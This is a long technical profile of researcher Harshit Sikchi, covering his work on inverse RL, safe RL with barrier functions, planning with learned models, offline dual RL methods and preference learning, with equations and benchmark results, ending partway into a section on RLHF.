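# Harshit Sikchi: Career and Research in Reinforcement Learning, Imitation and Preference Learning

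## Robotics and early reinforcement learning at Kharagpur and Carnegie Mellon, 2015–2020

Harshit Sikchi is a researcher at OpenAI who works on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. He has a doctorate in computer science from the University of Texas at Austin. Most of his papers are about training agents to act well using limited data, or using sources other than a hand-written score.

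### Basic concepts

Many times a second, a four-legged robot crossing a warehouse might read its current state (joint angles, speed and position) from its sensors and take an action by sending torques to its motors. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The reward function gives states and actions a numerical score, perhaps adding a point for every meter of progress and deducting points for falling over. The robot's task is to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward t steps away has weight γ^t.

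The value function gives the total future reward to expect from a state, or from a state and action. A robot that is about to trip is in a low-value state even though nothing bad has happened yet. With a perfect value function, the robot could act well by always taking the action with the highest value. In practice, the value function is a neural network fitted to data, and it is wrong in places.

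One source of data is the robot's own log of attempts under earlier, less skilled policies. Researchers call this off-policy data, and reusing it saves a lot of wear on the hardware. In offline reinforcement learning, the robot learns from a fixed log with no new trials, so it can't try an action missing from the log and find out that it is bad.

It is hard to write a reward function for "walk naturally", so imitation learning uses demonstrations from an expert instead. The simplest version copies the expert's action in each recorded state, but small mistakes then lead the robot into states that no demonstration covers. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that explains the expert's behavior and trains the robot with it. A person can also give preferences by watching two walks and saying which was better.

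Many imitation methods compare the robot's visitation distribution with the expert's. A policy's visitation distribution describes how often it reaches each state, or takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. If the two distributions match, the robot is behaving like the expert. A divergence measures how far apart they are, and the KL divergence is the most common choice.

### From Kharagpur to Carnegie Mellon

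By his own account, Sikchi studied for a bachelor's degree in computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur from 2015 to 2019 and spent most of his time in the Autonomous Ground Vehicle Lab, under Debashis Chakravarty. He led the lab's work on perception and planning, which involved finding lanes in camera images, segmenting those images into regions, and writing two path planners. This work led to a 2018 paper on lane detection with Tejus Gupta and Chakravarty. His bachelor's thesis, with Pabitra Mitra, was on safe reinforcement learning. He also worked on image segmentation at ETH Zurich for some time. In 2019 he moved to Carnegie Mellon University for a master's degree in computer science and joined David Held's robotics lab.

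In the summer of 2020 he worked on motion planning at Uber's self-driving unit, Uber ATG. A common kind of planner generates many candidate trajectories, scores each with a cost function and follows the one with the lowest cost, so it wastes computation if most candidates are poor. *Imitative Planning using Conditional Normalizing Flow* (Agarwal, Gulino and colleagues, 2020) introduced FlowPlan, a network trained to propose low-cost candidates. FlowPlan uses a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations that turns simple random noise into a complicated distribution whose probabilities can be computed exactly. Training pushes this distribution toward one where a trajectory's probability falls exponentially with its cost, while a second network, trained on human driving, keeps the proposals human-like. The dataset contained 6,500 25-second snippets of real driving. FlowPlan's best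 candidate had a clearly lower cost than that of a hand-built sampler when both drew few candidates, but the gap closed when they drew many. Engineers would still have to add emergency maneuvers such as full braking by hand. The paper won the best-paper award at a 2022 workshop of the robotics conference IROS.

### f-IRL: recovering a reward

FlowPlan relied on a cost function that engineers had written and whose weights they had tuned, while f-IRL is for tasks that have no such function. f-IRL began as a project for a Carnegie Mellon course in spring 2020. Its four equal first authors, including Sikchi and his lane-detection co-author Gupta, decided their order by rolling dice.

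The popular imitation learning methods at the time were adversarial. GAIL, the best known, trains a discriminator to distinguish the expert's data from the robot's, and rewards the policy for producing data that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The policy and discriminator train in alternation, so the reward keeps changing. Once the robot matches the expert, the ideal discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so it can't provide a useful reward for training a second robot.

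Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, looked for a fixed reward that could train a new policy from scratch. They worked in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the agent earns a bonus for keeping its behavior random, with a weight α. In that setting the best policy's trajectories have a known form: the probability of a trajectory is proportional to its probability under the physics, times the exponential of its total reward divided by α. That makes it possible to calculate how a small change in the reward would change the states that the best policy visits. The result is an exact gradient for the divergence between expert and agent:

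$$\nabla_\theta L_f = \frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\,G(\tau),\ \nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\,\big],\qquad G(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau} h_f\big(w(s)\big),\qquad w(s)=\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\theta(s)}$$

Here L_f is the divergence, θ denotes the reward parameters, and R_θ(τ) is the total reward along an agent trajectory τ of length T. The ratio w compares how often the expert and the agent visit a state, using their state distributions ρ_E and ρ_θ. The function h_f depends on the chosen divergence, and for the forward KL divergence it is minus the ratio. Gradient descent raises the reward on trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the agent. The algorithm trains a policy on the current reward, estimates the ratio, adjusts the reward and repeats.

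This removes the adversarial game but not always the discriminator. When the expert's data comes as samples, f-IRL still fits a discriminator in every round to estimate the ratio, though the policy never trains directly on its output. When the desired distribution can be written down, for example as a bell curve around a goal, f-IRL uses a density estimate instead. For the harder tasks, the team also mixed expert trajectories into the gradient, which speeds up learning but makes the gradient inexact until the agent matches the expert.

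The tests used simulated walking and running robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. With a single demonstration, the forward-KL version of f-IRL reached 82% of the expert's return on Ant, a four-legged robot, compared with 54% for the older maximum-entropy IRL and 60% for an adversarial method. With sixteen demonstrations, it reached 84% and maximum-entropy IRL reached 81%. On the three simpler robots, the two were about level throughout. In the transfer test, Ni and colleagues disabled two of Ant's legs and trained a new policy on the recovered reward. It scored 141, while the policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy robot scored −30. Maximum-entropy IRL scored 146, and training on the true reward gave 316. Recovering a fixed reward therefore helped with transfer, but f-IRL showed no visible advantage over maximum-entropy IRL.

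### Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization: staying within limits

In Held's lab Sikchi also returned to safe reinforcement learning, the subject of his bachelor thesis. The standard formulation gives the robot a reward and a cost, such as one unit for each step inside a hazard zone, and requires the expected total cost to stay below a limit d₀. The common Lagrangian approach adds a penalty for exceeding the limit and adjusts it during training. This guarantees safety only in the long run, so the robot may collide with many things before training ends. In *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) sought to keep every intermediate policy within the limit too.

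They built on work by Yinlam Chow and colleagues, who had used Lyapunov functions, a tool from control theory, to turn a limit on whole trajectories into a limit at each state. Suppose the current policy is safe and has an expected cost D. If a new policy adds at most ε of cost per step, the discounted total rises by at most ε/(1−γ). So the new policy stays safe if

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(d_0 - D)$$

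With a limit of 25, a current cost of 15 and γ = 0.99, the allowance is 0.1 per step.

The method, abbreviated LBPO, enforces the allowance with a logarithmic barrier. If Δ is the extra cost of the new action at some state, the training objective gains a term −β log(ε − Δ), which rises to infinity as Δ approaches ε. The update therefore stops short of the limit, and a larger β makes it stop earlier. A separate cap on the KL divergence between the old and new policies keeps each step small. The guarantee requires a safe initial policy, which the team obtained by first training on the cost alone, and accurate estimates of future cost. In practice those estimates always contain some error, which the barrier's margin is partly meant to absorb.

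The benchmark was Safety Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated navigation tasks, in which a point, a car or a four-legged "Doggo" reaches goals or pushes boxes past hazards. On eleven of the twelve tasks, at most 4% of the policies LBPO produced during training were unsafe. On the point robot's easiest goal task, 4% were unsafe, compared with 79% for CPO, a well-known earlier method, and 48% for the Lagrangian version of the standard algorithm PPO. The exception was the same robot's harder goal task, where 34% were unsafe and even training on cost alone had failed to find a safe policy.

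LBPO gave up some return for this safety. Another safety method had a higher return on nine of the twelve tasks, though Sikchi and colleagues describe LBPO's returns as competitive. On the easy point task, LBPO reached 48% of unconstrained PPO's return, while the Lagrangian method reached 83%. The four Doggo tasks provide little evidence about this tradeoff, because CPO's unsafe share was also zero there and no safety method exceeded 8% of PPO's return.

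The most useful part of the same paper may be a deliberately crude baseline that maximizes reward when the last policy was safe and minimizes cost when it was not. It did about as well as CPO and Chow's method, which both contain a similar recovery rule. Their more elaborate techniques for constrained updates apparently contributed little, and they stayed near the cost limit mostly by exceeding it and then recovering.

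*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) covers later Lyapunov methods, including some that add a Lyapunov penalty to the reward and others that learn an approximate Lyapunov function alongside the policy.

### LOOP: planning a few steps ahead

LBPO needs a learned value function for cost, just as ordinary methods need one for reward. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (LOOP; Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) combined two older approaches to rely less on the learned value function being accurate. Model-free methods such as SAC (soft actor-critic) learn a value function together with an "actor", a network that picks the actions with the highest estimated value. If that estimate is too high for a bad action, the actor will pick it. Model-based planners learn to predict the next state, simulate many action sequences and carry out the best. But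 the search takes more computation as the sequences get longer, and a short plan ignores everything after its last step.

LOOP plans H steps with the learned model and leaves the rest to the value function:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat M}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}r_{H-1}+\gamma^H\hat V(s_H)\right]$$

M̂ is the learned model and V̂ is the learned value function. Each r is the reward at one simulated step, and s_H is the state after the last step. With H = 3, the walking robot simulates three steps, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses V̂ to estimate the value of the final state. It then takes only the first action, observes its actual state, and plans again.

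The paper bounds how far this can fall short of the best possible policy π*:

$$J^{\pi^*}-J^{\pi_{H,\hat V}}\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[C(\epsilon_m,H,\gamma)+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\gamma^H\epsilon_v\right]$$

$$C(\epsilon_m,H,\gamma)=\epsilon_m\Big[R_{\max}\big(\gamma+2\gamma^2+\dots+(H-1)\gamma^{H-1}\big)+H\gamma^H V_{\max}\Big]$$

J is a policy's expected return. ε_v is the largest error of the value function, ε_m is the largest error of the model's next-state predictions, and ε_p is how far the planner's plan falls short of the best one. R_max and V_max are the largest possible reward and value estimate. The multipliers in C grow from 1 to H because prediction errors compound, so after t imagined steps the predicted distribution can be off by t times ε_m. The corresponding bound for an agent that looks only one step ahead and needs no learned model is 2γε_v/(1−γ).

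For example, suppose ε_m = 0.001, γ = 0.99, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values can reach 100.

| Horizon H | γ^H | Multiplier on value error ε_v | Accumulated model error C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 198 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 65 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 3.1 | 3.91 |

Most of the drop from 198 to 65 comes from the fraction in front of the bracket, since discounting has little effect over three steps (γ³ is 0.97). The proof assumes that the robot carries out all H planned actions before planning again, so value errors enter a third as often. In deployment, LOOP replans after every action, which the theorem does not strictly cover.

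Model error grows roughly in proportion to H within one plan. In this example, the fraction multiplying it shrinks enough to cancel that growth, so the model adds 19.8 to the worst-case gap at every horizon. If value estimates had a ceiling below 100, the model's contribution would rise with H. Ignoring search errors, three-step planning in the example has a better guarantee than the one-step agent once the value function is off by more than about 0.15 on its scale of 100. Sikchi and his co-authors expect value errors to dominate when data is scarce, because a model learns directly from observed next states, while a value function learns largely from its own estimates.

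Ideally, the value function would describe the planning policy itself, but that requires running the planner repeatedly in every training update, as the earlier method POLO does. LOOP instead trains the value function with SAC's actor, which needs only a single pass through a network, so it is faster. The team's reimplementation of POLO took about 84 hours for 100,000 steps of a simulated running task, while LOOP took about 7 hours.

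The catch is that the planner now collects the data while the value function describes a different policy, the actor. Sikchi and colleagues call this mismatch actor divergence, and it can destabilize training. Their remedy, actor regularized control (ARC), searches for the best distribution over action sequences within a limited KL divergence of a prior that includes the actor's proposals. The solution has a closed form,

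$$p_{\mathrm{opt}}\propto p_{\mathrm{prior}}\,e^{L/\eta}$$

where L is the predicted return of a sequence and η sets how strongly the search favors high returns. In the online experiments ARC drew 100 three-step sequences, scored them with five separately trained models, averaged them with exponential weights and repeated this five times. Without ARC, learning on the two-legged Walker task was poor.

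With ARC, LOOP needed far less experience than SAC on three locomotion and two manipulation tasks. Compared with MBPO, a strong method that uses its model to generate extra training data, LOOP performed about as well on locomotion and much better on manipulation. MBPO did better on Humanoid, the most complex body in the tests.

In the offline setting, LOOP leaves training unchanged and plans only when the robot acts, using a value function that another algorithm has already learned. It also penalizes plans on which the five models disagree. Average scores on the D4RL datasets rose by 15.91% over one base algorithm, CRR, and 29.49% over another, PLAS. The PLAS average depends heavily on one dataset of random behavior, where the score rose by 218%, but only from 0.89 to 2.83 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. Without that dataset, the average improvement is about 12%. The team also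 tuned LOOP's settings separately for each dataset. Still, some gains were large in absolute terms, such as from 32 to 56 for PLAS on a one-legged hopping robot. Keeping plans close to the actor mattered a great deal. On the same hopping data, CRR scored 66 by itself and 86 with LOOP, but only 15 when this constraint was removed, probably because the planner found plans ending in states that the data did not cover and the value function overrated.

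Planning also makes it easy to add a safety limit after training. A variant called SafeLOOP discards any plan whose cost exceeds the limit under the worst prediction of the five models. On two Safety Gym tasks, it earned more reward than CPO, LBPO and Lagrangian PPO, and learned orders of magnitude faster. All methods started from random policies, which put LBPO at a disadvantage because its guarantee assumes a safe initial policy. In a simulated model-car task, SafeLOOP learned to drift around a circle while staying inside the boundary. Planners without a value function at the end of the plan never learned to drift, because the reward for the maneuver comes only beyond their horizon.

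Sikchi and colleagues first presented LOOP at a machine-learning workshop in July 2020. The full version appeared in November 2021 at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), after Sikchi had moved to Austin for his doctorate. It was a finalist for best paper. OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, includes an implementation of SafeLOOP.

In *Improving RL with lookahead*, an article about the method for a general audience, Sikchi (2022) called efficient learning with lookahead "challenging and unscalable". He asked whether one could reduce actor divergence without tying the planner to the actor, and suggested offline reinforcement learning as one possible route. The LOOP paper had already tested a simple version of this by replacing SAC with offline algorithms. It worked on some tasks but did much worse than SAC on others.

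## Doctoral research on imitation and offline data, 2021–2025

In Austin, Sikchi turned from planning to learning from demonstrations, rankings, and logs of old and often poor behavior. He names Scott Niekum and Amy Zhang as his co-advisers. Niekum, who studies how robots learn from people, taught at UT Austin until 2022, according to the staff page *Scott Niekum* at UMass Amherst, and then moved there. Zhang worked at both UT Austin and Meta AI. Sikchi interned at NVIDIA in 2022, where he worked on reinforcement learning with very many possible actions, and at Meta AI in 2023. In the same years he contributed to Contrastive Preference Learning, a way to learn from preferences without a reinforcement learning stage.

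### Rank-game: demonstrations and preferences together

f-IRL, his earlier method, learned a reward from demonstrations alone. Demonstrations show the best behavior, but even an infinite number of them can't tell a robot which of two clumsy attempts is better. Preferences can, and they are easier to collect, but it takes a lot of them to pin down a complicated reward function. Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, proposed a method called rank-game that uses both.

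They started by observing that inverse reinforcement learning already uses a ranking, which places the expert above the current policy. It looks for the reward under which the expert beats that policy by the widest margin, then trains the policy to close the gap. Maximizing the margin makes sense for that comparison, but not for comparing two mediocre attempts.

Rank-game has two players. The reward player receives pairs of behaviors, each with a judgment that behavior i is no better than behavior j, and fits a reward function that respects those judgments. The policy player tries to collect as much of that reward as possible. The new part is the reward player's loss:

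$$L_k(R)=\mathbb{E}_{i\preceq j}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_i}\big[R(s,a)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_j}\big[(R(s,a)-k)^2\big]\Big]$$

Here ρ_i and ρ_j are the visitation distributions of the two behaviors. The loss pulls the reward toward 0 in states the worse behavior visits and toward a chosen number k in states the better one visits. Suppose A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and the three visit different states. The comparison with A pulls B's reward toward k, and the comparison with C pulls it toward 0, so it settles at k/2. A's reward ends up at 0 and C's at k. The same regression can therefore handle both an expert's demonstration, which ranks above the policy's current behavior, and a person's preference between two failed attempts.

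Sikchi and his co-authors proved a bound on how far the final policy can fall short of the expert. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√k and reaches zero if both players perform their tasks perfectly. In practice, moderate values of k worked as well as large ones and made learning faster. In theory, extra rankings can loosen the bound by narrowing the intended gap between agent and expert. The team expected these rankings to make up for this by guiding the policy better, and saw no loss of final performance in its experiments.

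When no preferences are available, rank-game can generate them by blending an agent trajectory with an expert one. An equal blend has a target of k/2, which smooths the reward between the two. These rankings are guaranteed to be correct only if the expert's true reward is linear in the observations.

The researchers also tested two training schedules. In the policy-led schedule, the reward player refits almost completely to the current policy's behavior, and the policy then takes a few steps. In the reward-led schedule, the reward changes slowly, using rankings from all past policies. The policy-led version adapted faster when the researchers switched the demonstrations from hopping forward to hopping backward during training, while the reward-led version adapted faster when they made the robot 20% heavier.

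In the locomotion tests, each method learned from one expert trajectory with the actions removed. On Humanoid, the hardest body to control, the two versions of rank-game reached 97% and 94% of the expert's score after two million steps, compared with 78% for f-IRL and 25% for OPOLO, a recent method that reuses old data. On the two-legged Walker, f-IRL reached 101%, compared with 94% and 93% for the two versions of rank-game. Rank-game generally needed less experience than the other methods.

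The team tested the preferences on two manipulation tasks, one in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen to a given orientation and one in which a gripper opens a door. None of the earlier methods that learn from observations could solve either task. Rank-game also failed with its automatic rankings, but it solved both tasks when ten ranked trajectories were added. T-REX, which learns from preferences without an online expert comparison, did not reach expert level. Microsoft's *Unifying learning from preferences and demonstration via a ranking game*, an article by the same four researchers, described rank-game's result as a first for learning from expert observations alone, though the added rankings were essential. The team sampled the ten trajectories from the training history of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and ranked them using the true reward rather than human judgments.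 On the door task, the method still worked when 60% of the rankings were noisy.

Unlike f-IRL, rank-game did not produce rewards that could train a new policy from scratch, probably because of its loss. When the only ranked pairs place the expert above the agent, the reward that exactly minimizes this loss is k times the output of an ideal discriminator, so it goes flat for the same reason as GAIL's reward.

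### Dual RL: one problem behind many algorithms

Rank-game has to keep running its policy to compare it with the expert, which is impossible when all the agent has is a fixed log. Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dual RL*, looked for a common structure in methods that can learn from such logs. They began with an objective for the policy to maximize:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d^\pi(s,a)\;-\;\alpha\,D_f\big(d^\pi\,\|\,d^O\big)$$

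The first term is the average reward under the policy's visitation distribution d^π. The second, weighted by α, penalizes deviation of d^π from a reference distribution d^O, usually that of the logged data.

The trouble is d^π, since finding out where a new policy goes normally means running it. Nachum and Dai had described a general way around this in 2020, based on a linear-programming view of decision problems from 1960. Instead of searching over policies, one searches over visitation distributions d. The average reward is then a simple linear function of d, but d has to be physically possible. A robot can be at a shelf only if it started there or traveled there from somewhere else, so every state has a constraint:

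$$\sum_a d(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{x,u}p(s\mid x,u)\,d(x,u)=(1-\gamma)\,d_0(s)$$

Here x and u are the previous state and action, p gives the probability that they lead to s, and d₀ is the distribution of starting states. Lagrangian duality replaces each constraint with a price V(s) for violating it. It is then possible to solve for the best d exactly, which leaves a problem in V alone:

$$\min_V\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[V(s)]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d^O}\big[f_p^*(\delta/\alpha)\big],\qquad \delta=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s)$$

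The function f*_p depends on the chosen divergence. The problem no longer contains constraints or the unknown distribution, so every term can be estimated from starting states and logged transitions. V acts as a value function. The first term pushes it down, and the second pushes it up wherever the reward plus the next state's value exceeds V at the current state.

The solution also says how much to trust each logged transition. With the χ² divergence, for which f(x) = (x−1)², the ratio of optimal to logged visitation is

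$$\frac{d^*(s,a)}{d^O(s,a)}=\max\Big(0,\ 1+\frac{\delta}{2\alpha}\Big)$$

A transition that matches V's prediction has weight 1, a better one has a higher weight, and one that falls short by 2α or more has weight 0. The agent can then learn a policy by copying the logged actions with these weights. Sikchi and his co-authors call this form dual-V. Their other form, dual-Q, keeps the policy in the constraints, so the policy and a state-action value function Q(s, a) have to be trained against each other.

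Several existing algorithms follow from particular choices of reward, reference and divergence. If the reward is zero everywhere and the reference is the expert's data, the objective reduces to matching the expert, and dual-Q becomes the imitation method IQLearn. With the real reward, the logged data as reference and the reverse KL divergence, dual-V becomes XQL, which was originally derived from a statistical model of value errors. Dual-Q with a different divergence gives CQL, which learns deliberately pessimistic values for unfamiliar actions.

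Many of these matches hold only with the semi-gradient, a common shortcut that treats the target r + γV(s′) as a constant during each update. The framework doesn't cover methods that treat control as sequence prediction, such as Decision Transformer, or methods whose reference distribution changes during training, such as PPO. Sikchi lists the paper as a spotlight presentation (top 5%) at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2024.

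### ReCOIL: imitation without a discriminator

The framework made a weakness of earlier imitation methods easier to see. Besides a few demonstrations with distribution d^E, an agent often has a large pile of mediocre data with distribution d^S. To use the pile, methods such as OPOLO and SMODICE rewrite the KL divergence from the expert:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d^E)=\mathbb{E}_d\Big[\log\frac{d^S}{d^E}\Big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d^S)$$

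This looks like the regularized objective above, with −log(d^S/d^E) as the reward. But it requires the mediocre data to include everything the expert does (the coverage assumption), and it needs a discriminator to estimate the ratio. If the two datasets barely overlap or the observations are complicated, a discriminator can tell them apart almost perfectly and still give useless ratios. Reinforcement learning then accumulates the discriminator's errors over many steps.

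ReCOIL avoids both requirements by matching mixtures. It blends the agent's distribution with the mediocre data, blends the expert's distribution with the same data in the same proportion β, and minimizes the divergence between the two blends. They are equal exactly when the agent matches the expert, whatever the mediocre data contains. After the passage to the dual, the χ² version is

$$\max_\pi\min_Q\ \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^S,\pi}[Q]-\mathbb{E}_{d^E}[Q]\Big)+\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{mix}}\Big[\big(\gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

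Training raises Q on the expert's actions and lowers it on the actions the policy chooses in states from the mediocre data. The squared term keeps each score close to γ times the next one, so an action that leads back toward the expert's path gets a high score even if no expert took it. This teaches the agent to recover from mistakes. ReCOIL still contrasts expert data with other data, but it does so inside the value function, which avoids the errors that a separate classifier would introduce.

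Sikchi and his co-authors tested the method on D4RL with one demonstration and a dataset of mixed quality. For the locomotion tasks, the dataset had a million transitions of random or medium quality, plus either 200 or only 30 expert trajectories. The table shows some of the scores, where 100 is roughly expert level.

| Task and extra data | Copying all the data | SMODICE | ReCOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
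| HalfCheetah, random + 30 expert | 2 | 2 | 77 |
| Walker, random + 30 expert | 1 | 107 | 83 |
| Hopper, medium + 30 expert | 47 | 48 | 50 |
| Pen, cloned + expert | 35 | −3 | 95 |
| Hammer, human + expert | 123 | 0 | 125 |

ReCOIL was best on most of the benchmark, and by a very large margin on some of the robot-hand tasks, where SMODICE's discriminator apparently overfitted. SMODICE was clearly best on Walker with random data. Another method, RCE, scored 66 on the Hopper dataset in the table. On the hammer task, copying all the data did almost as well as ReCOIL, so that result is little evidence for ReCOIL in particular.

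ReCOIL can also recover a reward by subtracting γ times the next score from the current one. The recovered reward had a correlation with the true reward of 0.98 on Hopper and 0.92 on Walker.

### f-DVL: a more stable loss

XQL, a method for offline reinforcement learning with a known reward, alternates between two steps. It fits Q(s, a) to the reward plus the next state's value, then fits V(s) to approximately the highest Q among the actions logged in that state. Because it never evaluates an action outside the log, errors in Q for unlogged actions don't affect training. But the second step uses an exponential loss, and training sometimes diverged.

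In the dual framework the exponential comes directly from the reverse KL divergence, so a different divergence gives a different loss. f-DVL fits V by minimizing

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar f^*(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big]$$

where f̄*(y) is max(y, 0) for the total variation divergence and max(y²/4 + y, 0) for χ². When Q exceeds V by 10, these losses are 10 and 35, while the reverse-KL function e^(y−1) is about 8,100. As λ approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q in the data. With total variation and λ = 0.9, it sits at about the 89th percentile.

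Sikchi and his co-authors reran XQL for the comparison, because its published scores were the best reached at any point in training instead of the usual final ones. These are the averages over the tasks in each D4RL group:

| Method | Locomotion (9) | AntMaze (6) | Kitchen (3) | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 78 | 51 | 48 | 64 |
| IQL | 77 | 63 | 53 | 68 |
| XQL, rerun | 77 | 29 | 49 | 56 |
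| f-DVL, χ² | 76 | 53 | 60 | 66 |
| f-DVL, total variation | 78 | 58 | 61 | 68 |

f-DVL clearly fixed XQL. On one medium-sized maze the score rose from 0 to 60. The evidence that it beats other methods is weaker. IQL, an older method with a hand-picked loss for the same step, has the same overall average. It did better in the mazes, and f-DVL did better in the simulated kitchen. On one small maze with varied data, CQL scored 84 and neither version of f-DVL got much above 50.

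### Goals and missing actions

Sikchi used the mixture idea again in two settings where the expert data is less complete. The first project, which he did partly during his internship at Meta AI, was *Score Models for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Sikchi, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023). It uses a fixed log to train a single agent to reach many different goals. There is no expert to match, so the method, SMORe, trains the agent to match the logged transitions that arrive at the goal. An exact match is impossible because no policy can spend all its time arriving, but getting as close as possible to that distribution maximizes a lower bound on the usual goal-reaching objective plus a bonus for randomness.

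SMORe led on 11 of 12 simulated tasks, though IQL was very close on some of them. The exception was a task in which a simulated ant had to hold a target speed. There GoFAR, a similar method that uses a discriminator, scored 168 and SMORe scored 155. When the expert share of the logged data fell from 5% to 1%, the gap between the two methods grew, as SMORe's average score dropped by 16% and GoFAR's by 36%.

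In the other setting, the agent has a log and expert observations without actions, such as those of a person demonstrating a task by hand. One common approach trains a model to guess the missing actions, and another trains a discriminator to provide a reward. In *A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets*, Sikchi, Chuck and colleagues (2024) avoided both with a method called DILO. Sikchi and Caleb Chuck, another doctoral student at Austin, were equal first authors. DILO uses the fact that the next state carries much information about the action that led to it. It learns a value V(s, s′) for moving from one state to the next, and its objective needs only three consecutive states at a time. The agent then copies actions from its own log, giving more weight to those that produced valuable moves.

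On a real robot arm at an air-hockey table, DILO hit a moving puck in 9 of 10 trials. SMODICE hit it in 4, and BCO, which guesses the actions, in none. In an easier task, moving an object around obstacles, BCO beat DILO in one of six comparisons, with 6 successes to 5, and tied it in another. In simulation, DILO also worked from camera images, although it succeeded only 15% to 25% of the time on the harder of two object-handling tasks. DILO compares raw observations, so the demonstrator and the robot have to look alike in the sensor data. For the demonstrations by hand, the team avoided this problem by tracking positions with an overhead camera.

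### Iterative Dual RL: correcting the ratio

Dual methods depend on the ratio d*(s,a)/d^O(s,a), which is meant to measure how much more often a given state-action pair would occur under a good policy than in the logged data. *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), led by Haoran Xu and Shuozhe Li with Sikchi as third author, found that many of these methods compute a different quantity.

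They first trained a discriminator with an additional set of expert data and used its output to weight how strongly the policy imitated each logged action. This simple method beat the best offline methods. It is impractical because anyone with that much expert data wouldn't need it, but it showed that accurate visitation ratios are useful.

The error comes from the semi-gradient. In that version, both terms of the objective average over all logged states, and the target for V is held fixed. Setting the derivative for V(s) to zero then gives

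$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[w(s,a)\big]=1\quad\text{at every logged state } s$$

where μ is the policy that produced the log and w is the learned weight. The weights average 1 in every state, including states that a good policy would never enter. They therefore compare only action probabilities, π*(a|s)/μ(a|s). Suppose the log contains a dead-end aisle where a warehouse robot turned left half the time and right half the time. An optimal robot never goes there, so both actions should have weight 0. The semi-gradient could instead give the less bad turn a weight of 2, and the new policy would learn to copy it. A neural network may then carry that habit over to similar-looking states that do matter. f-DVL uses the same kind of update, so the problem applies to it too.

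Xu and colleagues kept the semi-gradient step, which trains stably, and added a second step. The action ratios define a policy, and the constraint on physically possible distributions determines how often that policy visits each state. Duality again turns this into a problem that can be solved with logged data. Solving it gives a state ratio w(s). Multiplying w(s) by the action ratio gives the correct visitation ratio.

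Even with the correct ratio, the penalty keeps the policy close to the logged data. Iterative Dual RL therefore deletes every transition with weight 0 and repeats the procedure on the rest, so that the penalty pulls the policy toward better data. Deleting too many transitions would leave too little to copy. One or two rounds were enough on D4RL, but datasets with a few expert trajectories among mostly random data needed more.

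Both changes raised the scores. The full method averaged 91 on locomotion, 80 in the mazes and 75 in the kitchen, while a single round scored 73, 69 and 71. Filtering by the uncorrected action ratio scored 57, 51 and 68, worse than not filtering at all, because the deletions cut trajectories into fragments and the values at the breaks became too high. ReBRAC, which maximizes a learned value function directly, beat the full method 64 to 58 on medium-quality HalfCheetah data, and a diffusion-based method beat it 96 to 84 on one of the Walker datasets. The repeated rounds also slow training, and the method may generalize poorly from small datasets.

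## Human preferences and reward over-optimization, 2023–2024

In rank-game, an agent learned mainly from an expert, with some help from a few ranked trajectories. In 2023 and 2024 Sikchi co-authored two papers in which preferences were the main source of information. One introduced Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) and tested it on simulated robots. The other studied how a closely related family of methods goes wrong in language models. Both were responses to the standard procedure for learning from preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

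For a language model, RLHF usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good answers. The model then writes pairs of answers, people choose the better one in each pair, and the developers fit a reward model r(x, y) that scores answer y to prompt x. The fit assumes that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)), so a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance. This is the Bradley–Terry model. In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the model to maximize

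$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π_ref is the fine-tuned model from the first stage, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it.

### Judging behavior by regret

For robots, a person compares two short segments of behavior, each many steps long. The usual approach adds up the rewards in each segment and puts the sums into the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) instead argued, following a proposal by co-author W. Bradley Knox and others, that people prefer the segment with less regret, which is the one that gives up less expected reward compared with acting optimally.

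The regret of an action a in state s is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where V\* and Q\* are the state and action values for an agent that acts optimally from then on. Its negative is the optimal advantage, A\*(s, a).

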